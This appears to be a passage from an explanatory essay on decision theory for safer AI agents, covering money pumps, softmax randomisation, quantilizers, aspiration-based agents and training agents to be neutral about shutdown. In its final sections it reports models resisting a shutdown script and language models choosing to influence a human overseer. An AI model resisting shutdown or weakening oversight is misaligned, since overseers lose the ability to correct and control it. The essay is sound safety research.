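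The robot has less freedom if the designer cares about totals over many deliveries. Suppose it chooses between North and South on Monday, and between South and North-minus on Tuesday.

| Monday | Tuesday | Total battery | Total disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | South | 50 | 18 |
| North | South | 65 | 12 |
| North | North-minus | 81 | 6 |
| South | North-minus | 66 | 12 |

The last plan is worse than the second because it uses one more unit of battery for the same disturbance. On Monday the robot chose not to use 15 units of battery to reduce disturbance by 6, but on Tuesday it used 16 units for the same reduction. Each of the other three plans is best at some exchange rate between 2 and 3. Petersen works through a similar pair of choices in the discussion, where three of the four combinations are also acceptable.

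Thornley's rule would prevent this loss if the robot remembered on Tuesday that it had turned down North, but the rule would not prevent every such loss. Suppose Tuesday's routes are West, with a battery use of 20 and a disturbance of 10, and East, with 36 and 4. East is better than North at every rate in the range, so the rule allows the robot to take South on Monday and East on Tuesday. Its total battery use is then 61 and its total disturbance 13, while North and West would have used 60 with the same disturbance.

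Suppose every delivery offers the same reduction in disturbance but requires a different amount of extra battery power. A plan then avoids such losses only if it has a single cut-off, accepting the reductions that use less power than the cut-off and declining those that use more. Over many known deliveries, the robot therefore behaves almost as if it had one exchange rate between battery power and disturbance, though it can still choose that rate at the start. If each delivery matters separately, for example because a quiet Monday does not make up for a noisy Tuesday, the totals give the robot no reason to keep to a single cut-off.

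### Memory, foresight and commitment

To prevent these losses while keeping the preferences incomplete, a designer has to add memory to the robot. At the second step of the two-swap pump, the robot holds South whether it gave up North or started with South. A policy that depends only on the current route and offer treats these cases the same, so the state must also record the options turned down or the plan chosen. If the robot loses this record between the two swaps, or a second robot takes over without it, the loss becomes possible again. An agent with a complete ordering does not need the record, because if it ranks South at least as high as North, it never swaps South for North-minus.

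Foresight, by contrast, is also necessary for agents with complete preferences. At an exchange rate of 3, North is best, followed by North-minus and then South. A short-sighted robot with this ranking would also refuse to move from North-minus to South, so it would never reach North.

Commitment matters when chance events come before a choice. An agent that maximises expected utility can wait to see what happens and then pick the best option, because the best choices for each event make up the best plan. The robot with incomplete preferences has to choose a plan in advance and keep to it, as in the example with two kinds of morning. If totals over many deliveries matter, the plan also has to cover all the deliveries.

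Even with these additions, the robot has no reason to preserve the gaps in its preferences. Suppose an engineer offers to make it prefer South to North. It would then choose South whenever both were available, and its present preferences do not rank that as worse than choosing North. A designer who wants to keep the gap therefore has to protect it in some other way. The main reason to keep it, rather than fix an exchange rate of 2.5, is that some proposals for agents that accept being shut down depend on incomplete preferences.

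## Agents that choose at random among acceptable policies

These shutdown proposals train an agent to choose at random where it has no preference. Other designs use randomness to keep the agent from maximising a flawed score. In most of these other designs, the agent still maximises something, though often not expected reward.

### Why expected reward never requires a coin toss

When policies are ranked by expected reward, a mixture of policies is never better than the best policy in it, because its value is an average of theirs. Suppose a designer wants a program to play rock, paper and scissors equally often. Any Markov reward that makes this mixture optimal must give all three moves the same expected reward, so always playing rock is optimal too.

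A nonlinear function of the probabilities can make it unique. The usual choice adds entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), which is 0 when one option is certain and highest when all options are equally likely. The agent then maximises

Σ p(x)u(x) + τH(p),

where u(x) is the score of option x and τ, a positive number, sets how much randomness is worth. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one option to another must change nothing, so u(x) − τ log p(x) must be the same for every option. That makes p(x) proportional to exp(u(x)/τ), a rule known as softmax. If rock, paper and scissors have equal scores, the unique optimum is to play each a third of the time.

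If North, South and North-minus have scores of 3, 2 and 1, and τ = 1, the robot chooses them with probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. The combined measure is 3.41 for this mixture and 3 for always taking North.

Such an agent violates independence because it prefers a coin toss between two equally good routes to either route alone. The economist Mark Machina argued in 1985 that people's random choices can come from preferences of this kind. On his account, a person can have a complete ordering of lotteries and still choose at random because a mixture ranks highest, so random choice doesn't prove that a preference is missing.

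Any mixture maximises some function, just as any single chosen policy does if we label it 1 and the rest 0. For any target probabilities p*, the function −Σ (p(x) − p*(x))² is highest only at p*. Softmax is testable because its scores stay fixed across menus. In the example, the odds of North over South should be about 2.7 to 1 whatever other policies are on the menu.

One drawback of fixed odds is that a planner generating many slight variants of one route will choose that kind of route more often, even if none of the variants is an improvement. For example, the robot takes South 27% of the time from the menu {North, South}, but only 16% of the time if the menu also includes Twin, a route exactly as good as North.

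### Randomising because the reward is uncertain

The robot also takes North-minus 9% of the time, although North is better. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) object in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that an entropy bonus gives every action some probability, including very bad ones. They want language models to vary their answers when a request has several good ones, without adding poor ones.

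GX-Chen and colleagues' method starts with a probability distribution over reward functions. To score a policy, it draws several actions independently from the policy, takes the highest reward among them under each reward function, and averages these maximums. They prove that when the reward functions are equally likely and each rewards a different single action, the unique optimal policy for two or more draws chooses the rewarded actions equally often.

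For rock, paper and scissors, suppose that one move pays 1, each is equally likely to be that move, and the program draws twice.

| Policy | Chance that at least one draw pays |
|---|---|
| Always rock | 1/3 |
| Rock or paper, equally often | 1/2 |
| All three, equally often | 5/9 |

A program that could coordinate its draws would do better by playing rock once and paper once, which succeeds two times in three. Randomising helps only because the draws are independent and come from the same policy. The program still maximises an ordinary expected value, the expected best reward from a pair of moves, but it is limited in which pairs it can produce.

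The optimal mixture need not match the probabilities of the reward functions. If the three moves earn reward with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20%, the best policy for two draws plays them about 61%, 35% and 3% of the time. With more draws, the best policy spreads its choices more evenly, so the designer has to decide how many attempts should count.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The abstract, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reproduces, gives the example of an agent that maximises its stock-market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over policies, such as a model of what people usually do. It ranks the policies by score and samples one from the top fraction q of that distribution.

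Suppose ten equally likely policies score 1 to 10, and q is 0.2. The quantilizer chooses the policy that scores 9 or the one that scores 10, each with probability 1/2. Its average score is 9.5, compared with 5.5 for the base distribution and 10 for a maximiser.

This choice maximises expected score under a cap on probabilities. If b(x) is the base probability of policy x, the cap is

p(x) ≤ b(x)/q,

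which is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for every policy here. The best way to use the available probability is to fill the highest-scoring policy up to its cap, then the next, until the total reaches 1. That gives half to policy 10 and half to policy 9.

The cap also limits harm that the score leaves out. Let c(x) be the harm from policy x, which must not be negative. Multiplying both sides of the cap by c(x) and adding up gives

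Σ p(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ b(x)c(x).

With q = 0.2, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most five times that of the base distribution. If policy 10 causes 100 units of harm and the others cause none, expected harm is 10 under the base distribution, 50 for the quantilizer and 100 for the maximiser.

If the designer doesn't know which policies are harmful, no looser cap gives the same guarantee. If any policy had a probability above b(x)/q, all the harm might come from that policy, and the bound would fail. The quantilizer therefore has the highest expected score of any agent with this guarantee.

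A quantilizer's guarantee depends on how safe its base distribution is. If that distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and q is 0.001, the quantilizer's risk is at most one in a thousand. Applying the rule separately at each step weakens the guarantee because the factors of 1/q multiply. Over ten steps with q = 0.2, the bound is nearly ten million times the base harm, so it is safer to quantilize once over whole policies.

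Although the agent ranks every policy by score, no fixed ordering determines which ones it may choose. If policies 1 to 5 become unavailable and the other five are equally likely, the top fifth contains only policy 10, so the agent chooses that harmful policy every time. It stops choosing policy 9 because policies it would never have chosen were removed, which violates Sen's condition alpha. Adding ten useless policies to the original menu would instead spread its choice over the top four. A designer therefore has to justify which poor policies are on the menu as carefully as the scores of the good ones.

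### Agents that aim for a target

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give an agent a target instead of a quantity to maximise. The designer picks some metrics and a convex set of acceptable values for their expected totals, called an aspiration set. For example, an agent might have to buy ten apples or oranges in total and pay at most €1 per item. The method assumes a known, finite environment in which no state can recur. It works roughly as follows:

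1. Find reference policies whose expected totals surround a point in the target. With d metrics, d + 1 policies are needed. With one metric, they can be the policies with the lowest and highest expected totals.
2. In the current state, choose one candidate action by any rule the designer likes. For each reference policy, also choose an action that can move the expected total towards that policy's total.
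3. Give each candidate its own target by shifting the current one, and shrinking it if necessary, until it fits what the agent can achieve after that action.
4. Find probabilities for the candidates that keep the average of their targets within the current target. Among these, make the freely chosen candidate as likely as possible.
5. Draw an action, observe the next state, and set a new target there.

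Suppose the robot must use 30 units of battery on average, and without that requirement it would choose North because North causes little disturbance. North uses 40 units, so the method mixes it with South, which uses 25. Taking North with probability 1/3 gives an average of 30. If any average from 28 to 32 were acceptable, the robot could take North with probability up to 7/15, or about 47%.

The robot also has to adjust its target after chance events. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a clear street, where the rest of the trip can use 10 to 20 units, or a blocked one, where it can use 30 to 60. The average can then be from 20 to 40. A target of 30 is halfway along that range, so the robot's new target is halfway along the range for the street it finds, which is 15 if the street is clear and 45 if it is blocked. The robot has to remember this new target, because it could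 reach the same street with a different target.

The guarantee covers only averages. An agent that buys no fruit half the time and twenty pieces the other half still averages ten. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that reduce the variance, but this is a secondary criterion, and an agent can meet the target without following it.

The method does not need to rank policies within the target, but it still maximises in three places. First, the search for reference policies picks the action whose expected total, measured from a point in the target, lies closest to a given direction. Second, when there is only one metric, a reference policy can be the policy that maximises it, and the agent may take that policy's actions to balance a free choice on the other side. Third, Step 4 maximises the probability of the free candidate.

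The free choice can also depend on a ranking. Dima and colleagues propose several safety criteria, such as how far the agent strays from a default policy and how unpredictable it could make the future if it malfunctioned. They suggest combining the criteria into a weighted sum and choosing actions with probability proportional to exp(−β × weighted sum), where β controls how strongly the criteria count. This is softmax again, so at this step the agent maximises an entropy bonus minus the weighted sum. Their claim that the agent never combines its evaluation metrics into one value is true of the metrics in the target, but the safety criteria still need weights.

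Softmax is used instead of strict minimisation because a random action is expected to be unlikely to be harmful in some special way. Whether that holds depends on which actions are on the list, as it does for a quantilizer. The target also matters, because if the only acceptable total is the highest achievable one, the agent has to maximise. If the designer accepts any total above a threshold, the targets can shrink along the way, and the agent may then aim below the maximum even where the original goal would have allowed the maximum.

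### Preferences only between trajectories of equal length

In the shutdown proposals, an agent chooses at random between running for longer and stopping sooner. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains a theorem by Elliott Thornley that motivates them. Suppose an agent cares only about the results and can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Under some other assumptions, it will try to prevent the press if it prefers what happens without one, and try to cause the press if it prefers what happens after one.

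*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing the preference by training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is a complete history up to shutdown. A delivery robot might prefer ten deliveries to nine in a long day, and two to one in a short day, but have no preference between any long day and any short one. By the small-improvement argument, the robot's preferences are incomplete, so it is exposed to the money pump unless it plans ahead or remembers its past choices.

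Outside simple simulations, an agent usually chooses between lotteries over how long it will run before shutdown, because it can rarely guarantee any one length. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent with no preference between lengths should not give anything up to change their probabilities. They compare it to a customer who is happy to pick an ice-cream flavour by spinning a wheel, and who would be odd to bribe the shop assistant to bias the wheel. An agent that does make such a sacrifice could have shifted the probabilities without losing anything, by changing how it randomises when it has a free choice, so they expect training to remove this waste.

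Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, state a stronger rule that Thornley derives with some further conditions. If two lotteries can end at the same set of times, the agent prefers the one with the larger value of

Σ u(X | l),

where the sum runs over the possible lengths l, and u(X | l) is the expected utility of lottery X given that length. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear. Suppose that resisting shutdown costs the robot 0.1 units of value however long it runs.

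| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Value if early | Value if late | Expected utility | Sum over lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 99% | 2 | 10 | 2.08 | 12 |
| Resist shutdown | 1% | 1.9 | 9.9 | 9.82 | 11.8 |

An expected-utility maximiser resists, while an agent that follows the new rule allows the shutdown.

The new rule also gives each lottery a number. Thornley and colleagues argue that a competent agent never rules out any length, so all its real choices are between lotteries with the same possible lengths. If they are right, the deployed agent's preferences are incomplete only for comparisons it never has to make, and a scalar can represent its complete ordering of the options it does face.

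The number is not an expected utility, because its ranking violates the independence axiom. Suppose lotteries P and Q are each equally likely to end early or late. P is worth 4 if it ends early and 0 if late, while Q is worth 0 if early and 3 if late, so P ranks higher. If each is then mixed 50-50 with a worthless lottery that ends early 99% of the time, the expected value given an early end falls from 4 to 1.34 for P's mixture, but the expected value given a late end falls only from 3 to 2.94 for Q's, so Q's mixture ranks higher.

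### Training an agent to vary its lifespan

Thornley and colleagues train agents in small grids with coins of different values and a button that delays shutdown. The agent plays the same grid many times but cannot remember earlier rounds. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect at this length. Repeating a length therefore lowers the reward. Dividing by m makes the best short trajectory worth as much as the best long one.

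With two lengths, λ = 0.9 and 32 rounds, an agent that collects everything available earns a total of about 15.9 if it always chooses the same length, and about 32.7 on average if it tosses a fair coin each round. Strict alternation would earn more, but the agent can't alternate because it doesn't know what it chose before. Randomising is therefore optimal, as with the two draws in rock, paper and scissors. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest expected total chooses length as randomly as possible and collects as much as possible at each length. Training therefore maximises a scalar reward to produce an agent whose preferences are incomplete.

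They measure usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the expected share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, which is at most 1 when there are two lengths. Their original agents learned one grid at a time with a simple algorithm. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 new ones. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice descriptions of similar grids. In the table, "default" agents were rewarded only with the value of the coins.

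| Agent | Usefulness, default | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, default | Neutrality, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grid | 0.936 | 0.900 | 0.199 | 0.995 |
| PPO, new grids | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.747 |
| A2C, new grids | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.769 |
| Language model, new prompts | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.966 |

The new reward worked in all four settings, and the behaviour carried over to grids and prompts that the agents had not seen. On new grids, the agents trained with it collected a larger share of the available coins than the default agents did. The default agents did better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice reduced overfitting. The language model took significantly longer to reach full usefulness with the new reward.

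### Objections to the shutdown proposal

The usefulness score compares each choice only with others of the same length, so it can miss a loss of value. In 1,000 test prompts, the default language model pressed the button and took the more valuable coin every time. The model with the new reward did so 436 times and took the less valuable coin 564 times, yet both scored 1.000. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They expect the loss to disappear when agents choose between lotteries, but have not yet tested this.

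Even then, using the sum over lengths can reduce the agent's performance. Cullen and colleagues say that the agent would act roughly like a person who was certain they couldn't affect their chance of dying at each moment. If destruction counts as an early end to the trajectory, a delivery robot of this kind would not use battery power to avoid being crushed by a lorry, though it would still avoid damage that made its later deliveries worse. Thorstad argues more generally that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance.

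Cullen and colleagues also gave the language models 100 prompts with a choice about a human overseer. Influencing the overseer had a higher expected reward but reduced oversight, while the other option kept the oversight and had a higher reward given the trajectory length. The default model chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time, and the model with the new reward did so 47% of the time. This is a large reduction, but an agent that followed the sum over lengths would never choose that option. We would expect a rate near one half if the model had learned to choose at random between longer and shorter trajectories and did the same here. Thornley and colleagues reply to this worry that advanced agents will see such choices as choices between lotteries. The small model's behaviour doesn't support that reply, though it may not be a good guide to more capable agents.

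Thornley and colleagues also use a generous definition of lacking a preference. An agent lacks a preference between two options whenever it chooses between them at random, even if it favours one. By this definition, the softmax robot has no preference between North and North-minus, although it gives them different scores. In one test, they stopped dividing rewards by m and varied the value of one coin from a hundredth to a hundred times that of the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. But an agent that chooses one length 89% of the time also has a neutrality of about 0.5. They reply that even an agent that favours one option has no reason to give anything up to make that option more likely, since it could have chosen it directly.

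The argument that the agent won't resist shutdown also requires that resisting leave the agent with less to use on its goals. Thornley and colleagues think it almost always does, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power. An exception would arise if the only way to get more computing power also put the agent beyond the reach of its off switch. The extra power might help at every trajectory length, which would give the agent a reason to take it.

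Whether the drawbacks of such training are acceptable depends partly on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it. Thorstad reviews a test by Schlatter and colleagues in which a script would shut a model down partway through a list of maths problems. The three most capable of the thirteen models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Another team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that such results are weak evidence about situations where an agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. The results also give some reason to try clear instructions before accepting a loss of performance, although an instruction that works in a maths test may not work on an agent with more to gain from ignoring it.
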